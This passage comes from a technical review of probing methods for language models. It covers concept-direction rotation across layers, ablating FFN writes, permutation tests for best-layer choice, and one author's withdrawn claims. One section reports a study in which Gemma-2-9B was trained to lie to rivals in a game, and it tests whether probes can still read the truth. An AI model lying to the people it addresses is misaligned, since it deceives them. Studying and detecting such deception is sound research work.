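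The difference in spans explains part of this, but the main reason is that a class difference leaves out anything that varies equally in both classes. Suppose that true states are at (1, 0, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0, 0). Later sublayers rotate both by 29 degrees within the first two coordinates, to (0.87, 0.48, 0) and (−0.87, −0.48, 0). They also add 1.3 or −1.3 in the third coordinate, depending on the next word and equally often in each class. The rotation predicts the class difference perfectly, because the third coordinate averages out. But it accounts for only 37% of the later states' squared length, and the added third coordinate accounts for the other 63%. A concept's direction can therefore follow a shared rotation closely even when later sublayers have added most of the rest of the state.

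The sublayers can also produce the turn entirely by addition. Oskin approximates a layer's total write as a matrix A times the incoming state, so the next state is roughly (I + A)h, where I is the identity matrix. Two small examples show when this turns the whole frame:

- If A sends (1, 0) to (0, 0.55) and (0, 1) to (−0.55, 0), adding the write moves the two directions to (1, 0.55) and (−0.55, 1). Both have turned by 29 degrees the same way, and they are still perpendicular.
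- If A sends (1, 0) to (0, 0.55) and (0, 1) to (0.55, 0), the directions move to (1, 0.55) and (0.55, 1). Each has again turned by 29 degrees, but towards the other. The angle between them has shrunk from 90 to 32 degrees, and the best common rotation is no rotation at all.

The first example uses an antisymmetric matrix and the second a symmetric one. In Oskin's models, the antisymmetric part held about 68% of A's energy, slightly less than the 71% expected for a random matrix. That makes the turn look more like a by-product of ordinary writes than something the model specifically learned to do.

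All of this comes from one author's preprint on models with 125 million parameters, trained on one corpus. Only five of the nine training runs produced a usable model, and the averages cover those five. For some related evidence from other models, *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth* (Bhattacharya and Kolli, 2026) applied Procrustes alignment to every pair of neighbouring layers in six instruction-tuned models. The part of the change between layers that a rotation couldn't explain was largest at the final transition, which fits Oskin's account of a late, additive answer.

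They also found that the size of the rotation barely changed with depth, but this is harder to interpret. The distance between a rotation matrix and the identity is

√(2d(1 − cos θ))

if it turns every direction by θ. For 29 degrees in 768 dimensions this is 13.9, while a random rotation gives about √(2d), or 39. According to Oskin, Bhattacharya and Kolli warn that their values may be close to this random level. If so, we would expect them to be nearly constant whatever the model was doing. They present their measurements as descriptive, without a causal claim.

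It is also unclear where in a model the rotation is strongest. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) analysed how each layer of three large models responds to small changes in its input. According to Oskin's summary, it found mostly rotation in early layers and nearly symmetric responses in late ones. In Oskin's models, however, the FFN's contribution to the rotation grew about fourfold with depth. The two studies linearise the layers differently, and when Oskin computed both kinds of matrix for his own models, their cosine similarity was only 0.44.

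### Comparing concepts within a layer

We can avoid aligning layers by comparing concepts with one another within each layer. Rotating two directions together doesn't change the angle between them. If the directions for truth and certainty have a cosine of 0.6 at both layer 10 and layer 20, their relationship has persisted, however much the directions themselves have changed.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used this approach on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built directions for risk-taking with nine methods, which drew on instructions for a gambling task, the model's own choices in such a task, descriptions of risk-taking people, or broad personality profiles. For almost every method, the absolute cosine between directions from different layers was about 0.5 when the layers were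 two apart and close to the level of random vectors when they were eight apart. These directions turned faster than those in Oskin's models, where 29 degrees per layer would give a cosine of about 0.76 after two layers. The exception was a direction averaged over the model's own responses in a risk-seeking persona, which still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 between layers 14 to 16 apart.

The relationships between methods were much steadier. The families the two methods came from explained 60% of the variation in their cosines, and depth explained another 4.5%. Directions from the model's choices stayed nearly perpendicular to those from personality descriptions at every depth. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so this alone is not strong evidence that the arrangement was preserved. The cosines within families are more informative, and they did change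 with depth. Among the methods based on descriptions, they rose from about a quarter of the way through the model to the middle, then levelled off. Rotating all the directions together would have kept these cosines constant, so the layers must also have brought the directions closer together.

Kocielnik and colleagues recommend computing cosines within each layer and then averaging them, rather than averaging each direction over layers first. In their data, the two procedures gave cosines that differed by a factor of about eight. They attribute this to the rotation, because averaging a direction over layers mixes nearly perpendicular vectors. The advice is sound, but the explanation seems incomplete. If each layer's directions were exactly perpendicular to every other layer's, both procedures would give the same signed cosine. A gap could arise if some cosines change sign between layers,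 since positive and negative values cancel unless we take absolute values before averaging.

With more concepts, we can compare how their directions are arranged at two layers. We make a table of the cosines between every pair of concept directions at each layer, then correlate the matching entries of the two tables. The entries within a table aren't independent, because each concept appears in many of them, so we use a Mantel test. This compares the observed correlation with the correlations we get by repeatedly shuffling the concept labels of one table.

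Vicidomini fitted separate truth axes for types of fact such as a person's mother tongue or a place's continent. He compared two sentence endings, reading the model's state either at a final full stop or at the last word. The overall truth axes for the two endings had a cosine of 0.474, an angle of about 62 degrees, while the tables of cosines between fact types correlated at 0.775. The angles between the fact types' axes can therefore stay similar even when the overall axis changes direction substantially.

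This result compares two reading positions, not two layers, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show what happens across layers. The 0.474 is also for a pooled axis, fitted to all the facts together, while the 0.775 is for the axes of separate types. Vicidomini shows elsewhere that one type of fact can dominate a pooled axis, which in one case had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for continents. The pooled axis might therefore have turned by 62 degrees partly because a different type came to dominate it, even if not every type's axis turned that far.

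Tables of cosines can also be used to compare models whose residual streams have different widths, where a direct cosine isn't defined. Across Vicidomini's fourteen models, the arrangements agreed in all 91 pairings, with an average correlation of 0.798 after correcting for noise. At an early block, the average agreement was only 0.027 over the 55 pairings he reports. He concludes that the models form the shared arrangement as they process the sentence, rather than taking it from the wording.

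The early figure is weak evidence for this. When Vicidomini refitted the axes of the same model on different samples of facts, the early tables barely correlated with each other either, at −0.04 to 0.12. If a model's table changes this much between samples, it can't correlate well with another model's, whatever the underlying arrangement. His check on the starting vectors has a similar weakness. All the axes there were identical, probably because every sentence ended in the same full stop. The true and false states would then have had no difference to fit an axis to. Before saying that an arrangement changed between two layers, we need to know that each layer's table is reproducible on new examples.

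A probe fitted at one layer can fail at another even if the angles between concept directions don't change. If a rotation turns every concept's direction by 90 degrees, the cosines between the directions stay the same, but every frozen probe drops to chance. Anyone who wants to reuse a direction at another layer has to estimate the rotation or refit the probe there.

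## Testing whether a fall in readability is real

If a frozen probe scores worse at a later layer, refitting it there shows whether a new direction would do better. If the refitted probe also scores worse, we need to rule out two other explanations before concluding that the concept has faded. The probe may be too simple to find the concept at that layer, or its training examples may not distinguish the concept from another one.

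### From a single axis to a nonlinear probe

Trying probes in order of flexibility, starting with the least flexible, takes the least work. We start with the frozen axis, then refit a single axis at the later layer, then fit a full linear probe such as logistic regression. If that also scores worse, we try a probe that treats several dimensions separately, or a nonlinear probe such as a small neural network (an MLP probe). We compare each score with that of the same kind of probe at the earlier layer, because a more flexible probe may score higher at every layer.

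| Frozen axis | Refitted axis | Full linear probe | Nonlinear probe | What we can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | Holds | Not needed | The best axis has changed, but the concept is as readable as before |
| Holds | Falls | Holds | Not needed | Refitting has picked up something other than the concept |
| Falls | Falls | Holds | Not needed | The single axis misses the concept, but a linear probe can still read it |
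| Falls | Falls | Falls | Holds | Linear readability has fallen, but the information may still be there |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | None of these probes reads the concept as well as before |

Real results are usually harder to interpret. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares checkpoints of a model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, instead of layers. The score of a probe frozen on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. The paper warns against treating the refitted probe's loss of 0.072 as decay and the remaining 0.078 as rotation, because changes in the noise can lower a frozen probe's score without any rotation, and the refitted probe's loss shows only what one kind of probe can no longer find.

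A refitted single axis can also fail even if the truth signal hasn't weakened, because the leading singular direction has switched to another difference within the pairs, as in the earlier example. If later FFNs add large enough differences unrelated to truth, the refitted axis aligns with those and its AUC can drop to 0.5, while the frozen axis still separates true from false statements as well as before.

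Even at the layer where truth is most readable, a single axis can do much worse than a full linear probe. At the peak blocks of the fourteen models Vicidomini studied, the gap in AUC between the leading singular direction and a full probe ranged from 0.007 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2b to 0.150 in the larger Granite model. On a mixture of datasets, the gap was 0.203. A single axis's AUC could therefore fall by 0.1 between two layers even if the full probe's AUC stayed the same.

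In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the second and third singular directions did not close the gap. They added at most 0.02 at the peak, while the full linear probe added 0.062, so the missing information seems to be spread over more directions. A full linear probe can also fail if truth has different directions for different kinds of statement. For example, if truth shifts affirmative statements along (1, 0) and negated ones along (−1, 0), the two shifts cancel in a pooled sample. Fitting a separate probe to each kind of statement would recover both.

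Nonlinear probes can show whether a fall in readability is real in some cases. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In early layers, an MLP probe recovered more information about the relations than a linear probe did, but this advantage was gone by layer 10. Both probes did worse at every layer than a linear probe that saw only which words the caption contained. The late fall in readability therefore doesn't come from using a linear probe. This result applies only to the token that closes the caption, and the information could remain at other positions.

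*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarises a disagreement about how flexible a probe should be. Some researchers prefer simple probes because their success reflects the representation, and others prefer expressive ones because weak probes underestimate the information present. The case for expressive probes is stronger when the claim is that information has been lost, since a weak probe can miss information that is still there.

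When an expressive probe succeeds, it may have computed the label itself rather than read it from the layer. Suppose a layer stores two facts in separate coordinates and the label is whether they match. A linear probe can't read this label, but an MLP probe can compute it by comparing the two facts, even if the model never does. An MLP probe can also memorise. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that a word's identity becomes harder to read in later layers, and that part of what MLP probes recover there probably reflects memorisation.

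A control task, in which the labels carry no information about the concept, helps to detect this. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried a series of decoders on 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens could decode 61 of them, the tuned lens one more, and an MLP probe another five. None could decode the remaining five. On a task about the colors of objects, the MLP put the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but it did so 88% to 99% of the time on the control task, so the first result doesn't show that the probe had decoded the concept. There may be so few color words that a probe can fit nearly all of them into ten guesses.

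If every probe fails, a different family of probe is still worth trying. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed concepts from a model's representations and then tried to recover them. On one dataset, where always guessing the more common label would be right 50.1% of the time, an MLP reached 52.9%, but a method that looks up the most similar stored examples reached 57.3%. The difference is small, but the MLP alone would have made the removal look more complete than it was.

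### Removing attention or the FFN after the peak

Vicidomini tested whether truth really becomes less readable after its peak, and whether the FFN is responsible. He removed either all the FFN writes or all the attention writes from the three blocks after the peak. He then refitted the truth axis on the resulting states after the last of these blocks and measured its AUC on held-out pairs.

The baseline costs nothing extra. If we remove both kinds of write, the residual stream passes through the band unchanged, so the state at the end is the state that entered. Here are the results for six of the nine models:

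| Model | State entering the band | Intact run | FFN removed | Attention removed | Gain from removing the FFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.793 | 0.712 | 0.815 | 0.708 | +0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | 0.793 | 0.846 | 0.738 | +0.053 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.691 | 0.551 | 0.744 | 0.531 | +0.193 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.740 | 0.847 | 0.593 | +0.107 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | 0.574 | 0.785 | 0.536 | +0.211 |
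| Granite-3B | 0.682 | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.581 | +0.131 |

The AUC fell across the band in all nine intact runs, by 0.083 on average. Removing the FFN raised the AUC in all nine, by 0.053 to 0.211. (The preprint's text gives the smallest gain as 0.019, for Qwen2.5-3B, which doesn't match its table.) Without the FFN, the AUC was slightly higher at the end of the band than at the start, so attention by itself made truth easier to read along the axis.

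Removing attention lowered the AUC in eight models and raised it in one, Granite-3B. That rise of 0.011 is well within the sampling error of about 0.022 for a single AUC, and the drop of 0.004 in Qwen2.5-1.5B is also too small to mean much.

We can't add these effects together as separate contributions, because turning off the FFN in one block changes the input to attention in the next block, and therefore its output. In Llama-3.2-3B, the FFN lowers the AUC by 0.107 when attention is on and by 0.192 when it is off.

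My main doubt is about the probe. Vicidomini refitted the leading singular direction in each condition, but the band results don't include a full linear probe. The FFN might be weakening the truth signal, or it might be adding other differences within the pairs that are large enough to determine the leading direction. Removing the FFN would raise that direction's AUC in either case. In Llama-3.2-1B, its AUC fell from 0.691 to 0.551. A full linear probe had reached 0.831 at the peak, compared with 0.690 for the leading direction, but we don't know how much of that 0.831 remained after the band. We could find out by fitting logistic regression in all four conditions.

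Another possible objection is that switching off three FFNs pushes the model into states it would never normally reach. Vicidomini partly answers this with a gentler intervention. In most of these models, the FFN computes two lists of numbers, called the gate and the value, multiplies them entry by entry, and turns the product into its write. He left the FFN on but replaced one list at the final token with its average over the two sentences in a pair. Averaging the value raised the AUC by 0.064 to 0.123 across seven models, while averaging the gate raised it by 0.008 to 0.113. TinyLlama was the only model in which averaging the gate raised the AUC more than averaging the value.

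The gains are therefore unlikely to come just from breaking the model. But averaging the value also removes any unrelated differences in that list, so we can't tell from it whether those differences had determined the axis.

*From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) uses a related design to study how well a vision-language model represents depth in images. It removes one sublayer's writes from three-layer windows throughout the model but always reads the result at layer 35, so later layers can compensate for the removal or amplify it. Vicidomini reads the state at the end of the band, so the reading stays closer to what the band wrote.

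### Why the refitted axis gains more than the original one

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini also scored the run without the FFN along the axis fitted to the intact run. The AUC was 0.757, compared with 0.815 along the refitted axis and 0.712 in the intact run. So less than half of the gain, 0.045 out of 0.103, appears along the original axis.

If the scores are normally distributed, these AUCs correspond to d-primes of 0.79 for the intact run, 0.99 without the FFN along the original axis, and 1.27 without the FFN along the refitted axis. Without the FFN, the original axis therefore gives about 78% of the separation that the refitted axis gives.

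We should expect this result if the FFN both reduces the difference between the classes and rotates it. Removing the FFN then moves the classes further apart and changes the direction of the difference. The intact axis was fitted to states that included the FFN's rotation, so it is slightly misaligned with the new direction. Both axes were needed, because scoring only along the intact one would have understated the recovery, and scoring only along the refitted one would have hidden the change in direction.

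### Splitting the FFN write in two

An FFN write that scores negatively along a truth axis may still leave truth readable in another direction. To find out how much the opposition itself matters, Vicidomini split each write f into a part parallel to the axis and a part orthogonal to it. If the axis v has length 1, the parts are

f∥ = (f · v)v

f⊥ = f − f∥

The orthogonal part has a dot product of zero with v, so the score just after the write is

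(h + f) · v = h · v + f∥ · v

In the earlier example, where an FFN adds (−0.5, 1.2) to a class difference of (2, 0), the gap along the original axis falls from 2 to 1.5. Removing the parallel part, (−0.5, 0), restores the gap to 2, while removing the orthogonal part, (0, 1.2), leaves it at 1.5. An orthogonal write can change the score along this axis only if later sublayers read it and write along the axis in response.

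Vicidomini removed the parallel part in 18 interventions on single blocks in six models, and measured the AUC along the intact axis later in the model. The AUC rose in 17 of the 18 interventions, and the average change across all 18 was +0.014. Removing a random direction instead changed the AUC by −0.0001 on average, and never by more than 0.001.

The direction of the effect is convincing, but the reported p-value of 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ is too low because it treats the 18 interventions as independent, when several share a model and its sentences. The random control is also weak. In a stream with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about one two-thousandth of a write's squared length on average, so removing it barely changes anything. A better control would remove a direction that carries as much of the write as the truth axis but is unrelated to truth.

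A single intervention recovers about a sixth of the fall in AUC, which averaged 0.085 across three blocks in the five of these models that also appear in the band experiment. Even if the effects of three blocks simply added up, which nobody has tested, they would total 0.042. That is half of the average fall and about a quarter of TinyLlama's fall of 0.174. The comparison is rough because the band results use refitted axes, but Vicidomini also concludes that direct opposition doesn't account for most of the decay.

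This is consistent with the strongly negative d-primes for FFN writes in the previous experiments. Those d-primes divide the gap in a write by the write's own spread, which can be much smaller than the stream's. Suppose the stream has a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the write has a gap of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The write's d-prime is −1, but adding the write lowers the stream's AUC only from 0.760 to 0.749.

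Removing the orthogonal part at the block just after the peak had a larger effect in three models. It lowered the later AUC by 0.021 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.033 in OLMo-2-1B and 0.030 in TinyLlama. In the other three models, the later AUC stayed about the same or rose slightly. Vicidomini infers that later blocks use some of the orthogonal part to rebuild a truth signal along the axis.

That is plausible, but the orthogonal part is usually almost the whole write, so removing it disturbs the model much more than removing the parallel part. The intact axis also comes from a run in which later blocks had received the orthogonal part. To rule out general damage, we would first need to remove an equally large part of the write that later blocks don't use for truth. Neither test shows that the model needs the truth direction, because removing a single direction does not test necessity, as *Refit the Probe*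 (2026) argues.

### When the training examples create the loss

More flexible probes and component removal can't help if the fitting examples don't distinguish the concept from something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can make truth seem to vanish. A model plays a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial.

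Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on this game until it lied to rivals on every trial he evaluated. He then fitted a truth probe at each layer on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. Probes at some earlier layers classified the bit perfectly. In one training run, the AUC then dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and stayed at 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. Over three training runs, the final AUC averaged 0.006.

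When Jayabahu fitted the probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, its AUC on the same held-out rival trials was 1.000 from layer 4 to the last layer. This is evidence against the idea that the model hides or reverses the truth in its later layers.

With allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of them the probe should read. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit has an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Testing on held-out conversations with allies can't reveal the problem, because the two match there as well. The same ambiguity would affect an MLP fitted on the same conversations.

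The combined training set was also larger, with 700 conversations instead of 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. But a shortage of examples would normally push an AUC towards 0.5, not towards 0. The combined training set also didn't simply flip the sign of the probe, which would give a cosine of −1 between the weights of the two probes. In the trained Gemma model, the cosine was 0.98 at layer 4 and 0.53 at the last layer.

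Aliasing makes this kind of reversal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two other models learned to give rivals the same bit every time. Their ally-only probes had the same ambiguity but still read the true bit from rival conversations, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

The prompt states the bit, so the successful probes might be reading a retained copy of it. In a harder version of the game, the model has to compute the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule about whether the first should be longer or shorter. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, a linear probe fitted on both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. At layers 8 and 16, linear probes could already perfectly decode which queue was longer and which rule applied. An MLP probe might have combined the two and decoded the bit at those layers, before the model had computed it. This version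 doesn't fully reproduce the main result, because the model lied only part of the time and the ally-only AUC never fell below 0.374.

Refitting can even create a fall in readability that doesn't appear with a frozen probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to mislead rivals, without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each wording, again on allies only, had final-layer AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on one wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies.

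A frozen probe sometimes does worse than a refitted one. When Jayabahu took a direction fitted where the prompt stated the bit and applied it where the model had to infer the bit, the AUC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. If a frozen and a refitted probe disagree this sharply, we should look for test cases in which the concepts they might be detecting would give different labels.

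Vicidomini's sentences could have a similar ambiguity. In a pair from CounterFact, the model often assigns a higher probability to the true ending. An axis fitted on such pairs might partly measure how likely the last word was, and the fall in readability after the peak might mean that the model no longer needs that information. Adding true statements with unlikely endings and false statements with likely ones would separate truth from likelihood, and we could then repeat the tests at each layer.

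## Choosing a layer and controlling for depth

To claim that a concept peaks at layer 16, researchers fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one. That probe can score well by luck. The label can also be predictable from the example sentences alone, before the model has computed anything. If we compare layers by intervening on them, later layers have an advantage unrelated to the concept.

### The best of 29 layers

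If a model's states contained no information about truth, the held-out AUCs would scatter around 0.5, and the highest would usually be well above it. With 45 true and 45 false sentences, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of 29 independent probes would average about 0.62. Using held-out data doesn't prevent this, because we pick the best probe by its held-out score.

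Vicidomini measured this effect with a permutation test that repeats the whole search. He used 45 pairs of common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and the 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B (the starting vectors and the stream after each of 28 blocks). The test works as follows:

1. Fit and score an axis at every layer by cross-validation, and keep the highest held-out AUC.
2. Swap the true and false labels at random within pairs, so that the labels mean nothing but the sentences and pairs stay the same.
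3. Repeat step 1 in full, including the choice of the best layer.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the highest AUC is at least as high as the real one.

With B repetitions, the p-value is (1 + count) / (B + 1).

The real maximum was 0.938, at layer 16. With swapped labels, the maximum averaged 0.588, and its 95th percentile was 0.664. None of the 200 repetitions reached 0.938, so the p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. The average of 0.588 is lower than the 0.62 expected from independent layers, probably in part because neighbouring layers share most of their content.

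If we had swapped the labels but scored only layer 16, the 95th percentile of the AUC would have been roughly 0.60. A best-layer AUC of 0.63 would therefore look significant in a single-layer test but not in one that repeats the search for the best layer. The threshold also depends on the number of pairs. On 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, the AUC was only 0.638, but the p-value was again 0.005.

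Searching over more probes raises the best score we would expect by chance, so the permutation test has to repeat the whole search. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight places in every block, which would give 224 candidates in a model with 28 blocks. With 45 pairs and independent scores, the best of 224 useless probes would score about 0.67 on average. If we also choose the token position or the type of probe by looking at the scores, the test has to repeat those choices too.

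Odonnat and colleagues call the improvement at the best place an oracle gain, because finding that place requires the test results. For language models, they also tried always reading the normalisation step before the FFN at 60% of the model's depth. This fixed rule recovered, on average, 86% of the oracle gain over the final layer's residual stream. They based the rule on their own evaluations, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic for new models.

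Vicidomini's test shows that truth is readable somewhere in the model, but the AUC of 0.938 at layer 16 is probably a little too high because it is the highest of 29 held-out scores. Subtracting 0.088, the amount by which the swapped-label average exceeds chance, would overcorrect, because chance inflates the highest score less when a few layers are clearly better than the rest. A better method is to choose the layer on some of the pairs and measure the AUC on others.

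The test also doesn't measure how precisely we have located the peak. We can check this by choosing the layer separately on each half of the data. Henry did this for a layer he selects from the shape of a concept's separation curve. The two halves gave the same layer in only 55.2% of 134 combinations of model and concept. For Gemma-2-2b, the layers matched for 3 of 16 concepts, compared with 6 to 14 of 17 for the seven other models he checked.

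### When the last word gives the answer away

A permutation test can't show whether a probe detects truth or only wording that correlates with it. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with both, so a probe that relies only on wording can easily pass.

Vicidomini adds a full stop to every sentence. Without it, the last token is the answer itself, so the starting vectors already differ between the two sentences in a pair. A probe can use this difference on new pairs if some words appear more often as true answers than as false ones. Across six models, Vicidomini found an average held-out AUC of 0.534 on the starting vectors (range 0.480 to 0.549).

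That effect is small, and some of it may be noise, since the sampling error for one model is about 0.02. No block has run at this point, so none of the effect can come from the model evaluating the statement.

At the full stop, the starting vectors are identical, so every comparison is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.500. In models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector at the start, this holds only if the sentences also contain the same number of tokens.

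The full stop also changed a conclusion about the layers where truth is most readable. The average gap in AUC between a full linear probe and a single axis was 0.094 with the full stop but only 0.016 without it, which would have made truth seem to lie almost entirely along one direction. Vicidomini attributes the smaller gap to the identity of the answer word.

If a probe on the answer token has an AUC of 0.56 at layer 3, we can't conclude that the model has started to represent truth there. Much of that score may have been available from the words alone, before the first layer, and the first few blocks may also have made properties such as a word's frequency easier for a linear probe to use.

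Probing at the full stop doesn't completely solve this problem. The AUC is 0.500 at the start because the tokens are identical, and it would be 0.500 even if the answer words completely revealed the labels. Attention in the first block can copy information about the answer word to the full stop, where a probe at layer 1 can use it. We should therefore compare early scores with the scores of a probe fitted on the answer word's own starting vector, or test on pairs whose answer words never appeared in the fitting data.

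A low score at an early layer is also harder to interpret when the probe is fitted at the full stop. The model might have computed that an answer is false at the answer token by layer 8, but attention might not move that information to the full stop until layer 12. The curve would then show the information arriving at the full stop, several layers after the model computed it.

### Why later interventions look better

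Henry proposed choosing a layer based on where a concept's direction stops turning. He assumes the direction has settled by the last layer of each segment of the separation curve, and tests that direction at the next layer, which he calls the handoff layer. Within a segment, separation may peak while the direction is still turning.

He compared the two choices by removing directions from the residual stream while the model ran. This leaves only the part of each state orthogonal to the removed direction.

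In one condition, he removed the settled direction at the handoff layer of every segment. In the other, he removed the direction found at each segment's peak. He then measured how much class separation remained at the model's last layer, and counted a larger loss as evidence of a better probe. (Whether such a loss shows that the model uses the direction is a separate question.)

The handoff layers won in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69.2%). A test on the win rates of the 29 models gave p = 0.0013, so the advantage doesn't come only from counting many related concepts in a few models.

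But a handoff layer is never earlier than the peak of its segment, and later removal has an advantage because fewer blocks remain to add the direction back. Suppose each of 20 blocks adds 0.1 to the gap between the class means, always along the same direction, so the final gap is 2. If we remove that direction at layer 10, the remaining ten blocks add 1.0, and half of the final gap survives. If we remove it at layer 15, only a quarter survives, so the later removal looks twice as good even though the two probes are identical.

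Henry's design makes this advantage as large as possible for the last segment of every concept. No layer follows that segment, so he uses the model's last layer as the handoff, and no blocks remain after the removal to write the concept again.

### Controls for direction, depth and location

Henry also compared the settled directions with random ones. In 472 combinations, removing the concept's direction at the handoff layer reduced separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In every combination, removing the concept's direction reduced separation more than removing any of the ten random directions.

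Comparing against a random direction rules out the possibility that removing any direction would do the same damage. It can't explain why removal works better at the handoff layers than at the peak layers, because both conditions remove a direction fitted to the concept. In the example with 20 blocks, removing the concept's direction would do clearly more damage than removing a random one at both layer 10 and layer 15, and removal at layer 15 would still look more effective.

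To control for depth, we need to remove a concept direction at a similar depth without using the handoff rule to choose the layer. Henry's first attempt used one control layer for each combination, matched in depth to the shallowest handoff layer. The handoff layers did better than the control layers in 361 of 382 combinations, by an average of 41.9 percentage points of separation.

The comparison was unfair because the handoff condition removed directions at 2.57 layers on average, while the control removed them at only one. The control layer was also about 36% of the way through the model, while the deepest handoff layer was at about 96%.

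Henry compared each handoff layer with its own control at matched depth. The handoff layers did better in only 263 of 493 combinations (53.3%, p = 0.456), and the controls did better by 5.7 points on average. Two GPT-2 models, in which removing the direction often increased separation, account for the controls' average advantage. Without those models, the handoff layers did better by 1.9 points on average.

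Henry also left out four models with known measurement problems, which raised the win rate to 61.2% (p = 0.037). But he tried eight combinations of exclusions and statistical tests, and only this one gave a p-value below 0.05, so he does not claim an advantage.

He concludes that the original advantage was mostly an effect of depth. The control shows that the exact handoff layer is not special, but it is a weak test of whether settling matters. The matching rule picks the closest available layer, which is normally next to the handoff layer. If the direction has almost settled there too, both conditions remove nearly the same direction at nearly the same depth, so we should expect similar results whether or not settling matters. A better test would compare concepts whose directions have settled with concepts whose directions are still turning at the same depth.

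Henry's remaining control tests whether his rule does better than picking a layer at random. It replaces the handoff layer with a randomly placed window of the same width and uses the concept direction estimated there. Across thirteen models, the handoff layer did better than the random windows in 169 of 221 combinations (76.5%), though only about 19% of the individual combinations had p-values below 0.05.

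The random-window control doesn't match depth. Random windows fall throughout the model, while handoff layers tend to be late, so we would expect the handoff layer to beat them even if settling were irrelevant. Its losses are therefore more informative than its wins. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the handoff layer beat the peak layer on 9 of 17 concepts but beat the random windows on only 6.

| Compared with the handoff layers | Handoff wins | What else differs |
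|---|---|---|
| Peak layers | 341 of 493 (69.2%) | The handoff layers are later |
| One control layer per combination | 361 of 382 (94.5%) | The handoff condition removes directions at more layers, and later |
| One control layer per handoff layer | 263 of 493 (53.3%) | Very little, since the layers are usually neighbours |
| Random windows | 169 of 221 (76.5%) | The handoff layers are usually later |

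The handoff layers' advantage over the peak layers doesn't seem to come from luck in choosing the layer. In the split-half check, Henry chose the layer on one half of the pairs and did everything else on the other half. The handoff layers did better in 112 of 134 combinations, compared with 113 when he chose the layer on the same half.

### What Henry withdrew

The first version of the preprint presented the unfair depth control as confirmation that settling mattered. It reported an advantage of 32.5 points, which Henry could not reproduce even with the original design. The second version reverses that conclusion and withdraws or reverses many others:

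| Claim in version 1 | Position in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Settling adds 32.5 points beyond the effect of depth | Reversed: no reliable advantage after matching the number and depth of layers |
| Models with standard attention prefer handoff layers, while those whose attention heads share some computations do not | Withdrawn: 13 of 17 and 6 of 9 models prefer them, which is not a significant difference |
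| The preference depends on scale, with a threshold around 400 to 500 million parameters | Withdrawn: win rates in smaller models range from 6% to 88% |
| Henry finds the handoff layer from a threshold on the speed of rotation | Withdrawn: his code takes it from the segment boundary |
| Gemma-2 encodes concepts with unusual precision | Withdrawn: 250 pairs are too few to estimate its directions reliably |
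| The method beats probes based on principal components | Withdrawn because he had never tested it; a later comparison with one such method found them nearly equal |
| A settled direction stays stable through the rest of the model | Withdrawn: he measured only one further layer |
| How much a direction turns is unrelated to how late it settles | Reversed: concepts that turn more tend to settle later |
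| Directions in OPT models turn less than in other families | Reversed: they turn slightly more than average |
| Handoff layers come later in larger Pythia models | Withdrawn: the trend depends on which segment he counts |

Henry also withdrew several explanations of why individual models behaved differently. He stopped treating the ratio between concept and random directions as an effect size because the ratio grows with the width of the model. He also corrected his statement in version 1 that the main experiment measured separation at the layers where he removed the directions. He measured it at the last layer, which makes the depth problem worse.

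The 69.2% win rate is close to the 68.5% in version 1, so mainly the interpretation has changed. Results for single models are less stable. The win rate for Pythia-160M fell from 59% to 29% when Henry repeated the measurement with the same number of pairs, and he can't explain why.

### What to report with a layer number

A paper that names a best layer should show the score at every layer. If the curve is nearly flat from layer 12 to layer 20, the exact peak means little. The error bars should come from resampling the pairs, because repeating the cross-validation on the same pairs gives a much smaller error. Vicidomini reports a standard deviation of 0.003 across five ways of splitting 250 pairs at the peak layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B's residual stream, far below the sampling error of about 0.022. Repeating the search for the best layer in each resample also gives a range of plausible peak layers.

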